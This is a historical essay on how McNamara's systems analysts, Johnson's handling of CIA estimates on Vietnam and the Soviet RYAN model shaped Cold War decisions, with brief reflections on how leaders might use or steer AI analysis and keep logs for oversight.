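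AI could also make generals easier to override. Obama struggled in 2009 partly because the people who wanted 40,000 troops also wrote the alternatives, and he needed a four-star officer to break with his colleagues before he could see a serious smaller option. A president with a capable AI system under his own control could get a 20,000-troop plan the same day. But the Pentagon would still hold the data on which any such plan depends, and it would have its own system to help it argue that the plan won't work.

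## How systems analysis fared under McNamara and Johnson

Robert McNamara became defence secretary in January 1961, after a few weeks as president of the Ford Motor Company. He built a civilian staff to routinely produce options that the generals had not written, the kind Barack Obama struggled to get on troop numbers nearly fifty years later. He hired young economists, many from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had grown up advising the air force. They compared what the services asked for with cheaper or more effective alternatives, a method they called *systems analysis*. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), James Schlesinger, a RAND economist unrelated to Kennedy's historian, described it as rigorous thinking, "hopefully quantitative", about what a course of action would gain and cost.

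### What the analysts did

Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956, ran the new staff, which began inside the Pentagon comptroller's office. According to his *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he was confirmed as assistant secretary for systems analysis in July 1965, which made the head of the office one of the department's senior civilians.

The analysts first changed the budget. Each service had drawn up its own, divided into categories such as pay, procurement and construction. The navy's Polaris submarines and the air force's Minuteman missiles were both meant to strike back after a Soviet attack, but nobody had to compare them. The analysts introduced *programme budgeting*, which grouped weapons by purpose across the services and projected their costs several years ahead. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith later defended the system in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Stanford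 Graduate School of Business, where Enthoven went on to teach, lists six ideas behind the system. One is that decisions should follow explicit criteria of national interest instead of compromises among institutions. Another is that the analysis should be open to all parties, and this openness later helped McNamara's opponents.

Once the weapons were grouped, the analysts could work out what another billion dollars would buy. According to the State Department's summary of the book, they estimated that retaliating with a hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet citizens, 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. The second hundred would therefore kill about 15 million more people, fewer than half as many as the first, and each further hundred would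 add less.

These numbers helped McNamara refuse weapons, but he could not work out from them how much destruction would deter an attack. He decided that the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough, which Enthoven and Smith call a judgement that the president and Congress accepted. The calculations alone did not determine the size of the missile force either. The air force wanted several thousand Minutemen, and McNamara settled on 1,000. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that Kennedy's staff thought 450 would do, and that McNamara told the president he was asking for 950 because Congress would murder him if he asked for less.

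McNamara sent the comparisons to the president in draft memoranda. One to Johnson on nuclear forces set out three options. McNamara rejected the most ambitious, which aimed to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviets did, as very expensive and probably infeasible. By 1968 the memoranda covered 16 subjects, from strategic weapons to naval replenishment ships, according to a list in *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting Memoranda, 1968*. The services saw the drafts and could object, but their objections had to address McNamara's figures.

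### Why McNamara wanted it

Congress had strengthened the secretary's authority over the services in 1958. A secretary without his own analysts still depended on the services' studies and assumptions, so he could trim their requests but had trouble disputing them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority, but the services had much of the real authority. McNamara's analysts helped him judge a proposal's worth for himself, so he could reject it with some idea of the consequences.

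The analysts also gave McNamara arguments he could use in public. As a former car executive, he would have looked foolish claiming better instincts about bombers than Curtis LeMay, by then head of the air force, but he could reasonably ask LeMay what another hundred bombers would destroy that the missiles would not already have destroyed. Such questions moved the debate from combat experience, where the generals were bound to win, to costs and effects.

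McNamara got much less help from his analysts on Vietnam. *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of *How Much Is Enough?*, reports that the office had no part in the major decisions on the war and that the Joint Chiefs scoffed at the informal studies Enthoven offered. Some of these studies criticized measuring progress by counting enemy dead. Enthoven and Smith complained that nobody insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. McNamara wanted better information, but accurate figures were hard to get through the chain of command. He also had less to gain politically, because an honest analysis of Vietnam could have weakened a policy he had helped to make, whereas an analysis of bombers strengthened him against the air force.

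### The casualty table

In the fight over missile defence, the analysts faced Congress as well as the generals. The army had been developing interceptors since 1955. In 1959 it proposed to spend $13–14 billion on Nike-Zeus, which Dwight Eisenhower refused to build. By late 1966 its successor, Nike-X, was nearly ready for production. The Soviets were building a defence around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs wanted to protect 25 American cities, and Congress had voted about $168 million in production funds that the administration had not requested.

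McNamara answered in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He compared a 25-city defence, essentially the Chiefs' proposal, with a heavier 50-city defence, and estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976. According to the State Department, Enthoven's office probably produced the similar estimates in McNamara's annual statements to Congress. In the table, a Soviet response means that Moscow has added mobile missiles to overcome the defence, 200 against the smaller system and 650 against the larger.

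| American defence | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviets strike first: no response | Deaths if the Soviets strike first: with response | Deaths if the US strikes first: no response | Deaths if the US strikes first: with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – | 80 million | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million | 15 million | 75 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million | 5 million | 70 million |

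The 25-city system would save 85 million people in a war the Soviets started if they did nothing to counter it, but 10 million if they responded. McNamara called the assumption that they would do nothing "most unrealistic" because the Soviets wanted to be able to retaliate after an American first strike, just as the Americans did after a Soviet one. A defence that cut American losses from 80 million to 15 million or fewer, as in the last two columns, might persuade Moscow that Washington could risk attacking. The Soviets would build more missiles to restore the threat, and both countries would have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

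He also doubted the cost estimates and the technology. Past experience suggested that the estimates were 50 to 100 per cent too low, and he expected a defence against the Soviets to cost about $40 billion over ten years, because places left out, such as Tampa and Birmingham, would demand protection too. The short-range interceptor had fully succeeded in one of six tests. Nobody knew how many nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would blind the radars, or whether programmers could prepare the computers for every kind of attack. He noted that if the army had been allowed to build Nike-Zeus in 1959, most of the system would have needed replacing almost before it became operational.

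This is a strong case against the large system, but the table did not settle the matter as firmly as McNamara suggested. He wrote that after a Soviet response the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense", yet the 50-city defence would still have saved 25 million people, about an eighth of the population. The saving also depends heavily on what one expects the Soviets to do. If q is the chance that they respond as the table assumes, the 50-city system saves an average of

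90 − 65q

million lives in a war that they start. McNamara put q close to 1, which gives 25 million. A general who thought the chances were even would get 57.5 million from the same table.

McNamara's cost estimates give that general some support. If the Soviets were content to be able to kill 22 million Americans in retaliation, they could offset the defence for a quarter of what it cost the United States. To be able to kill 44 million, they would have to spend as much as the Americans did, and for 66 million, about $1.67 for every American dollar. But in the table the Soviets restore the toll to 70 or 75 million, which would have cost them more than the defence cost the Americans, and they had a smaller economy. McNamara thought they would spend the money. He may well have been right, but he was forecasting Soviet behaviour, and his analysts' skill in cost accounting gave them no special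 insight into that.

The death estimates were also rough. McNamara warned Johnson that small changes in the pattern of attack would change them greatly, and the estimates left out deaths from firestorms and disease. In 1967 he gave the public a figure of 120 million deaths, which a defence costing $12.2 billion would cut to 40 million and one costing $21.7 billion would cut to 30 million, as Time reported in *The ABM*.

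In the memorandum, McNamara did recommend a "light" missile defence system for about $4 billion, aimed mainly at China, which had just tested a nuclear-armed missile. The system would reduce American deaths from 5 million to zero in an attack with 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack with 75. He did not expect China to have a significant number of such missiles before the mid-1970s. According to an earlier memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published, the Chinese threat did not justify a decision to deploy.

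China's progress could explain the change, but so could Congress. McNamara told Johnson that public opinion was perhaps the hardest problem with refusing to build a defence against the Soviets, since most Americans would at first want one simply because Moscow had one. A light system was easier to justify politically than no system. Politics may therefore have influenced the recommendation before it reached the president, but the memorandum alone does not show how much.

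### Why Johnson approved a limited system

In January 1967, Johnson heard arguments for and against missile defence. The Joint Chiefs argued that Nike-X would protect a substantial part of the population even though it could not stop every attack. Past and present presidential science advisers opposed a large defence, and James Killian, who had advised Eisenhower, was not persuaded that even the light one was needed. Johnson then asked Congress for money to deploy a system but put off the decision to build it while he tried to open arms talks. That June, he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, but Kosygin would not accept that defensive weapons were the problem. Pressure to deploy continued at home. In a speech held by the Ford Presidential Library (1967), a critic reminded Johnson that five months had passed since his budget message and demanded that the country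 prepare faster to deploy.

On 18 September McNamara told a meeting of newspaper editors in San Francisco that a heavy defence against the Soviets would be futile, because they would build more missiles. Near the end of the speech he announced that the United States would deploy a light defence against China. He warned of a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons and said people would press to expand the system.

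Morton Halperin, who had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, tried to explain this odd performance in his 1972 article *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*. Halperin argued that Johnson wanted to avoid both a break with McNamara and a fight with the Chiefs and powerful senators such as Richard Russell, an old ally who chaired the Armed Services Committee. An election was due in 1968, and the Republicans could accuse Johnson of leaving Americans undefended while the Soviets protected Moscow, much as Kennedy had attacked them in 1960 over a supposed "missile gap". Deploying a small system weakened that charge and let Johnson avoid a break with either McNamara or the Chiefs.

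It helped that the participants could describe the system differently. Halperin points out in *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) that McNamara called it a defence against China, while the Chiefs and Russell called it the beginning of a large defence against the Soviet Union. Johnson said nothing about its purpose. The first construction looked the same as it would have if the government had meant to protect cities from a large Soviet attack. In Time's report on the announcement, *The Missing Card*, critics dismiss the Chinese threat as "just an excuse" and name the administration's domestic opponents as one of the real targets.

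Richard Nixon's handling of the programme supports the political explanation. In March 1969 he redirected it from protecting people against China to protecting American missiles against a Soviet first strike. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, a study of the two decisions, considers explanations based on the national interest, bureaucratic politics and the arms industry, and concludes that each president chose the rationale that suited his domestic needs.

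Still, McNamara's analysis seems to have helped limit the size of the system Johnson approved. Johnson never approved the 25-city system that the Chiefs wanted, and the one he did approve was close to what McNamara had recommended nine months earlier. But Congress and the coming election made it very hard for him to build nothing. A leader who uses AI in this way could truthfully say that he had consulted it and had chosen one of the options it had rated acceptable, even if he chose for reasons that were not part of its analysis.

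McNamara had also misjudged the politics. People near several proposed sites objected to nuclear-armed interceptors being based there, instead of demanding protection. Nixon's version survived the Senate in 1969 by a single vote. A treaty with Moscow limited such defences in 1972, and the United States shut down its only completed site in 1976.

### The services hire their own analysts

The military services complained about McNamara's analysts in the early 1960s, then began to recruit their own. American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* attributes part of the hostility to the analysts' youth and occasional lack of tact. But complaining did little to counter the analysts' cost tables, so in 1966 the navy set up a systems analysis division under Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the navy, and the army and air force enlarged their own analysis staffs.

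Some officers were already good at systems analysis. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief, ordered Glenn Kent, an air force brigadier general, to study the full range of programmes for limiting damage from a nuclear attack. Kent later ran the air force's own analytical staff. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he recalls "a competition of sorts" between Brown's office and the Systems Analysis office, so even McNamara's civilians had more than one source of analysis.

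Systems analysis had given McNamara an advantage because the services did not have it. Once the navy could answer a study from Enthoven's office with its own, the two sides had to argue about assumptions, such as how the Soviets would react or how often a radar would break down, and on many of these an admiral's opinion carried as much weight as an economist's. McNamara could hardly have prevented this, since he had told the services to justify their requests in his terms, and they could learn how because the analysis was open to all parties.

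Members of Congress also resented the Systems Analysis office. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and his allies objected to young civilians overruling experienced officers, and often to losing weapons they wanted. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy, told Congress that the American colonists would never have revolted against George III if they had decided on cost-effectiveness grounds. Melvin Laird, a former congressman who became defence secretary in 1969, gave the services back much of the initiative. They drew up their own programmes within spending limits he set, and Systems Analysis mostly reviewed those programmes instead of proposing alternatives.

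It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the services' new skills. The office depended so heavily on McNamara's support that it would probably have lost influence anyway after he left in February 1968. The services' studies gradually reduced its advantage, but its influence fell sharply under Laird, who faced an unpopular war and shrinking budgets and needed the services' cooperation more than he needed an independent staff to challenge them.

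A president who adopts AI to check on his departments could lose his advantage much faster than McNamara did. The services took several years to recruit and train analysts, but a department can license the president's AI model in weeks. The Pentagon is already rolling out AI tools to its workforce.

### Programme budgeting outside the Pentagon

Johnson was impressed enough to order programme budgeting for the rest of the federal government on 25 August 1965. Agencies had to define their objectives, compare ways of meeting them and project the costs for several years, but many had few people who could do this. Their spending often depended on existing laws and on congressional committees with favourite programmes, and budget officials went on preparing the annual budget in much the same way as before. The Spectator (1969) described a widespread feeling among officials that Johnson had grossly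 oversold an idea nobody had properly tested. In June 1971 Nixon's budget office told agencies that they no longer had to submit the programme budgeting documents.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied budgeting, had seen the trouble early. In *PPBS* (1967) he distinguished two meanings of efficiency. *Pure efficiency* means meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, which is a technician's job. *Mixed efficiency* means changing the objective to suit the money available, since whether an objective is worth pursuing may depend on its price. Suppose a health department asks an analyst for the cheapest way to vaccinate every child. The analyst finds that the last tenth will cost as much as all the others and recommends stopping at 90 per cent. That may be sensible, but the analyst has decided that some children will go without, a choice for which voters would normally hold a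 politician responsible.

In a later essay Wildavsky argued that programme budgeting demanded knowledge that nobody had and mostly produced paperwork. He thought defence had been a special case because it had an established group of analysts, years of earlier research and a secretary who understood the work. The experience of civilian departments fits this view. Few of their heads had a staff like McNamara's or needed the method to win an argument. When they ignored the memoranda, their subordinates soon learned to treat the documents as a chore.

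### What the defenders reply

Enthoven and Smith thought that critics judged systems analysis by a few famous disputes. Their best example is probably the defence of Europe. Western governments had long assumed that the Soviet army's 175 divisions made a conventional defence hopeless, which left NATO relying on nuclear weapons. The analysts compared soldiers, equipment and costs, found that many of these divisions were small or only partly manned, and concluded that the two alliances were much closer in strength than a count of divisions suggested. The Stanford Graduate School of Business claims that most of the controversial decisions of the 1960s later became settled policy and that the Pentagon kept the methods. The school is describing its own professor's work, but the Pentagon did keep using programme budgeting for decades after the civilian agencies dropped it.

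The budget for the 1968 fiscal year also gives the defenders some support. When McNamara took the $77.7 billion budget to Johnson in December 1966, he and the Joint Chiefs disagreed on only five major issues, including missile defence, a new bomber and a new long-range missile. Some of their agreement on the rest may have come from persuasion, and some from officers no longer asking for what they knew McNamara would reject. If officers did hold back requests, his staff affected many decisions without any recorded override.

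Systems analysis may therefore have had more influence over supply ships and ammunition stocks than over the weapons that senators argued about. The same could happen with AI. A president who rejects its advice on a war might still sign a budget containing hundreds of its recommendations, because voters haven't heard of them and rivals have no reason to contest them.

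## How Johnson treated intelligence on Vietnam

The CIA sent Lyndon Johnson and his advisers assessments of the Vietnam War throughout his presidency. They did not dispute some discouraging assessments in 1964, but in 1967 his officials spent months pressing the agency to change one. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) compares the two years to explain when leaders ignore intelligence and when they try to alter it.

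### Why leaders try to change intelligence

A leader who receives an unwelcome estimate can accept it or *neglect* it, which means ignoring it or picking out the parts that suit him. He can also *politicize* it directly, by demanding a different conclusion and rewarding or threatening the analysts, or indirectly, by letting them know what he hopes to read.

No law obliges a president to pay attention to intelligence, so Rovner finds it puzzling that one would risk a scandal by politicizing it. Robert Jervis's account of why leaders dislike intelligence suggests that they would mostly neglect it. Rovner argues that leaders also use intelligence to sell their policies. The public assumes that agencies with secret sources know things that nobody else does, and a president can cite those agencies without giving details. But an agency that openly disagrees with the president weakens the impression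 that everyone with access to the secrets supports him.

A leader will pressure intelligence agencies only if he has publicly committed himself to a policy, so that retreat would be embarrassing, and faces what Rovner calls a *critical constituency*, a domestic group that can wreck the policy or end his career. This group may be voters, Congress, his own party or a protest movement. The stronger the commitment and the opposition, the more direct the pressure should be. If either is missing, he can use or ignore the estimate without pressuring anyone to change it.

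Rovner tests the theory on six episodes, ending with the American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003. He chose most of the episodes because politicization had occurred, so they can't show how often leaders meet both conditions and still leave the analysts alone. The contrast between 1964 and 1967 is more useful, because the president and the war were the same in both years.

### War games and dominoes, 1964

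From 6 to 9 April 1964, the Pentagon ran a war game called SIGMA I-64 to test its ideas for putting pressure on North Vietnam. Three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies took part, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, quotes the game director's judgement that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could deliver by air and commando raids, and keep up its attacks in the south. He was describing South Vietnam's capabilities at the time, which were much smaller than those of the American air force.

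Senior officials played another SIGMA war game at the Pentagon in late summer 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing. The players included McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and the generals Earle Wheeler and Curtis LeMay. Kempster (1985) described the game in a newspaper article, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the SIGMA games projected that American bombing would fail and that the war would be long and costly, with severe political consequences at home.

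The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates on which America would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang, but some of the players later helped to decide on those moves. The players' forecast of how North Vietnam would respond is better evidence of foresight, because none of them controlled that response.

In February 1965 Bundy recommended sustained bombing anyway, and it began in March. The Hoover Institution finds little evidence that the games influenced policy. Officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank played another round from July 26 to 30, which the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) describes. On July 28, without waiting for the game's results, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

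Johnson himself prompted the other warning in late May 1964 by asking whether the CIA believed the *domino theory*, the idea that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. His government had adopted the theory that March in a secret policy paper, which predicted that almost all of Southeast Asia would probably come under communist dominance if South Vietnam fell.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, answered on 9 June with *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964). The board doubted that any country except possibly Cambodia would quickly fall to communism after South Vietnam and Laos. Any further spread would take time, during which events might turn against the communists. American power in the region rested on island bases from the Philippines to Japan, which the United States would still hold. But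 the board also wrote that losing the two countries would be "profoundly damaging", chiefly because Washington had promised so often and so publicly to prevent it.

Willard Matthias, an analyst with the board, had gone further the day before in a paper on world trends. He wrote that the communist countries were drifting apart and that European allies thought America made too much of distant conflicts. In his view, the best Washington could hope for in Vietnam was a "prolonged stalemate". He also warned that an outside power could stake its prestige on a crisis "to a degree incommensurate with the intrinsic or strategic value of the area".

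Rovner looked for traces of the two papers in the records of Johnson's meetings, in Bundy's memos and in later memoirs. He found almost none, and concludes that the administration ignored them. That conclusion is a little too strong for Kent's paper. A note filed with the CIA copy shows that on 15 June William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, had it added to the papers for a meeting that evening in the secretary of state's conference room. At least one senior official read it. Robert McNamara recalled in his 1995 memoir that it had seemed to confirm his fear that a defeat would damage American credibility, though, as Rovner points out, he left out its passage against the domino theory.

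The timing also made the papers easy to set aside. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, by June most of Johnson's advisers already favoured holding off on open attacks against the north. There was no decision for the estimate to reverse that month. When there was one eight months later, nobody seems to have gone back to the estimate.

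Johnson had no political reason to argue with the CIA. He had avoided committing himself to any particular plan, and in June 74 per cent of Americans approved of his performance. In the week that Kent delivered his paper, the White House received about 50,000 letters, cards and telegrams, of which 188 concerned Vietnam. In late August the Chicago Tribune obtained Matthias's paper. The State Department gave copies to the other reporters the next day, and coverage soon ended.

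### Counting the enemy, 1967

Three years later, the United States had nearly half a million troops in Vietnam and was fighting a war of attrition. It aimed to kill, capture or win over enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them. Officials called the moment when losses overtook recruitment the *crossover point*. They told the public it was close, and they needed a count of the enemy to show this.

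The American military command in Saigon kept that count, which stood at about 299,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, could not see how the figure could be right. Given the losses and desertions that the command reported, the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, should already have been running out of people. Captured documents, especially from Binh Dinh province, suggested that they had many more people to draw on. Adams also noticed that parts of the count never changed, such as the 103,573 guerrillas that the command listed month after month.

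Much of the dispute was about whom to count. The command wanted to leave out the Viet Cong's political organisers and village self-defence forces, whom its officers did not consider soldiers. The self-defence forces were mostly part-time and poorly armed, and included many women, children and old men. Adams replied that part-time irregulars supplied replacements for the regular units and laid the booby traps that, by his estimate, caused a fifth of American casualties.

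In June 1967 the CIA's estimators drafted a special national intelligence estimate, which was meant to give the joint view of all the intelligence agencies. Their draft put enemy strength at 460,000 to 570,000, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency would not go above 296,000. In August George Carver, who advised CIA director Richard Helms on Vietnam, suggested listing the military and other groups separately. Both sides submitted figures, which Rovner reproduces.

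| Group | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops and main Viet Cong units | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Village self-defence forces | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Political organisers | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

The two sides now agreed on the size of the groups they had been quarrelling over. They were 60,000 apart on the rest, a gap that a footnote could have explained. They still had to settle whether to print a figure for the other 210,000 people at all.

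General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander in Saigon, explained in a cable why the command did not want to count the self-defence forces. Including them would put enemy strength at 420,000 to 431,000, and the press had been told 299,000. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success over the recent months" and that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" whatever caveats it gave them. Abrams had a point, because newspapers would probably have reported that the enemy had grown by 40 per cent when the command had only changed how it counted.

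But the larger number was also bad news about the war itself. The crossover point depends on how fast the enemy's army loses and gains people, and a large reserve of half-trained villagers makes losses easier to replace. The final estimate put enemy losses at 170,000. That is about three-quarters of an army of 223,000, the lowest figure in the published range, but only about a third of the 491,000 that the CIA had counted in August. The losses also included casualties from groups that the estimators had left out of the total, such as villagers who died laying booby traps.

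In early September Carver took a delegation to Saigon to settle the matter. The officers there refused to agree to any figure above 298,000. Carver cabled Helms that they were "stonewalling, obviously under orders", and that General William Westmoreland, the commander, had in effect ordered them to stay below 300,000. Robert Komer, a former Johnson aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, complained that the CIA's approach would give "a politically unacceptable total". Helms then sent Carver a cable, still secret when Rovner wrote, and on 14 September Carver gave way. Helms later said he did not remember ordering this, but that Carver knew his view that they needed an agreed figure and that it "didn't mean a damn" which one.

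The estimate published in November gave a range of 223,000 to 248,000. It described the self-defence forces and political organisers without giving numbers for them. The CIA did not add a footnote recording its dissent, although agencies normally did when they disagreed.

The administration used the estimate immediately. Officers in Saigon presented it to reporters as the combined view of military and civilian intelligence. Westmoreland flew home and said on television that his forces were winning the war of attrition and that American troops might begin to leave within two years. Helms included the estimate in a digest he sent to every member of Congress at the new year.

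Johnson needed the help because his approval had fallen to 38 per cent by September, and in a Gallup poll that March almost two-thirds of respondents thought his administration was not telling the truth about Vietnam. Congress had turned against his spending, and senators from his own party were attacking the war. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. They suffered enormous losses and held almost nothing for long, but the offensive came just after Americans had heard that the enemy was wearing out.

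### The memorandum for Johnson alone

In the same week that Carver gave way in Saigon over how to classify villagers, Helms sent Johnson a much more subversive document, which undermined the main reason for fighting. His analysts had considered what would happen if the United States lost the war. They expected a withdrawal to destabilise Southeast Asia, but thought the risks "more limited and controllable than most previous arguments have indicated".

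Helms sent the paper for the president's eyes only. His covering note warned Johnson that it was sensitive, "particularly if its existence were to leak", and he wrote in his memoirs that a mere rumour of it would have been "political dynamite". Rovner mentions no other reader in the administration at the time and no attempt to change its conclusions. Johnson could set the paper aside because nobody outside the administration knew he had it.

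These cases are good evidence for Rovner's theory. Matthias's paper became public in 1964, when few Americans were paying attention to Vietnam, and the Helms memorandum stayed secret, though it arrived when the country was arguing about the war. Neither provoked a fight. Officials did fight over the count of enemy troops, which was controversial and bound to reach the newspapers.

This history also counts against the idea that intelligence chiefs bend because they grow too close to the president. Helms regularly attended the Tuesday lunches where Johnson and his senior advisers discussed the war, and he still told Johnson something that no one else in that circle wanted to hear. John McCone, the director in 1964, had lost his influence with Johnson by that summer and was desperate to regain it. That should have made him easy to pressure, but nobody tried.

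Some scholars offer a psychological explanation instead. In *The Psychological Puzzle*, Moretti draws on *Fixing the Facts* (2011), where Rovner developed his argument, but thinks leaders' attachment to their first choices matters more than their political position. Johnson did hate it when his advisers disagreed. Rovner replies that Johnson hated it in 1964 too, so this cannot explain why his officials started to pressure the CIA three years later.

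A simpler explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that correcting the enemy count would have meant admitting that a figure officials had given out for years was wrong. Bureaucracies resist such admissions even when no president is in trouble. By contrast, Kent gave Johnson a general judgement about the future of Asia, and the government had never published an earlier version for reporters to compare it with.

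### Misuse or reasonable judgement

The political scientist James Wirtz doubts that the administration politicized the 1967 estimate. According to Rovner, Wirtz argues that the CIA's revision used poor methods and was largely wrong, that counting enemy troops was traditionally the military's job, and that a White House determined to dictate the answer would have been unlikely to go through months of conferences. Rovner accepts that both troop counts were defensible, but he argues that an administration that only wanted accuracy would have been satisfied with Carver's divided table, which gave both counts and the reason they differed.

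Rovner's argument is more convincing, mainly because the estimate had no footnote recording the CIA's disagreement with the generals. The president was entitled to believe his generals, but members of Congress who read the estimate should have been told about the disagreement, and they could not learn of it from the text.

Johnson's part is much less clear. He knew about the dispute, but Rovner finds no evidence that he told anyone to change a number. On 6 September he asked Helms for a report on everything the United States had achieved in Vietnam, but not on its failures. Helms sent it on the 9th, while the argument in Saigon continued, and may have taken the request as a sign of what Johnson wanted to hear. However, the ceiling of 300,000 seems to have come from Westmoreland's headquarters, which had its own record to protect.

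The decision to bomb in 1965 is easier to defend. Bundy's memorandum to Johnson of 7 February 1965 put the chances of success between 25 and 75 per cent, according to a study published by the National Security Archive. Bundy thought bombing was worth trying because losing South Vietnam would do much more harm than a failed campaign.

Let C be what the country loses by bombing, and V the loss it avoids if the bombing works. If the chance of success is p, bombing is worth trying when pV > C. V must be more than four times C if p is 25 per cent, but only more than a third larger than C if p is 75 per cent. An official who thinks defeat would be ten times as great a loss as the bombing will therefore bomb at either end of Bundy's range, and a more precise forecast within that range would not change his decision.

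The neglected warnings concerned the other two quantities, V and C. Kent's board gave Johnson reason to think V was smaller than he had supposed, though still large. The war games suggested that C was much larger than the price of the aircraft, because failed bombing would lead to a long ground war. Johnson could have considered both warnings and disagreed, but the records contain so little sign of anyone weighing them that it is hard to call this a reasonable judgment.

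Johnson might also have wondered about his analysts' motives. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) describes a case of *bottom-up politicization*, in which intelligence officers slant their work to suit their own policy views. From 1965 to 1970 CIA economists wrongly insisted that Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. A CIA historian later interviewed those involved and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to widen the war. The case shows that a president who overrules the CIA is not always overruling neutral experts, but it does not excuse Johnson, because none of this was known when he decided to bomb.

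### If the analyst had been a machine

An AI system would probably have changed little in 1964. Johnson could have asked it about the domino theory and received the same answer as Kent's in a minute, but he could have forgotten it just as easily. He could also have kept the answer to himself more easily than he kept the Helms memorandum, because no analysts would have had to write it and then stay quiet.

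By 1967 a leader could have got the estimate of enemy strength he wanted from an AI system without having it falsify anything. The military command relied on battle reports and interviews with defectors and put less trust in captured documents. A system given only the material the command trusted would have produced a lower count. A system instructed to count military units and leave out part-time villagers would have reproduced the command's subtotal of 221,000, with every step correct. A president who disliked the answer could have commissioned another system, just as he could already turn to the Defense Intelligence Agency, or he could have asked for a list of achievements instead.

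Personal pressure is the one method that would not work directly on software. When the CIA's George Allen questioned the official figures, Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, reportedly told him, "I'm sorry you won't support your president." A government can still pressure the people who run the software, though, and can dismiss them, as the Trump administration dismissed senior intelligence officials in 2025. Software would also be a poor substitute for Sam Adams, who kept objecting after his superiors had settled and eventually told the public.

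However, an AI system's analysis can leave a much better record. A complete log from 1967 would have shown the estimate of enemy strength falling from 460,000–570,000 in June to 431,000–491,000 in August and 223,000–248,000 in November, along with the change of instructions that produced each drop. A log of only the final answers would have shown far less, because the manipulation lay in the definitions and the choice of evidence.

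Drafts and cables from 1967 recorded the dispute, but Congress could not use them because the officials who held them kept them secret. Much of the argument came out only in the 1980s, after CBS broadcast a programme about it and Westmoreland sued for libel. A log would restrain a leader only if someone outside his control could read it while the estimate was still in use. If the Senate Armed Services Committee had been able to read such a log in November 1967, Westmoreland would have had to explain to the senators why 210,000 people were missing from the estimate.

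That kind of access can make leaders and analysts less candid. Helms could write frankly about defeat because he trusted Johnson to keep the paper secret, and Johnson might never have asked about the domino theory if he had expected senators to read the question. One solution would be to open the log to a committee whenever the government cites an analysis in public, and to seal a leader's private questions for some years. Under that rule, Johnson could still have ignored Kent and Helms, but he could not have published the November estimate without showing Congress the CIA's count.

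## The Soviet RYAN computer model

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s faced no opposition senators or free press, so they had less reason than Lyndon Johnson to want an intelligence estimate rewritten for public use, but the intelligence they received was still badly distorted. The KGB, the Soviet security and spy service, was looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and its headquarters kept asking officers abroad for more. It also built a computer model that reduced the rivalry between the two countries to a single score. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

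The fullest account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board's investigators read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but they depended on defectors and secret reporting for information about events in Moscow. The National Security Archive (2015) published the study after seeking its release for 12 years, with the sources of many claims still blacked out.

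### How the model produced a score

According to the Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into operation in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model.

Military and economic specialists assembled about 40,000 weighted measures of national strength. They reportedly chose the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

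The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they would have preferred 70. Some in the KGB expected technological progress to raise the score gradually, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the heads of the KGB and the armed forces would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

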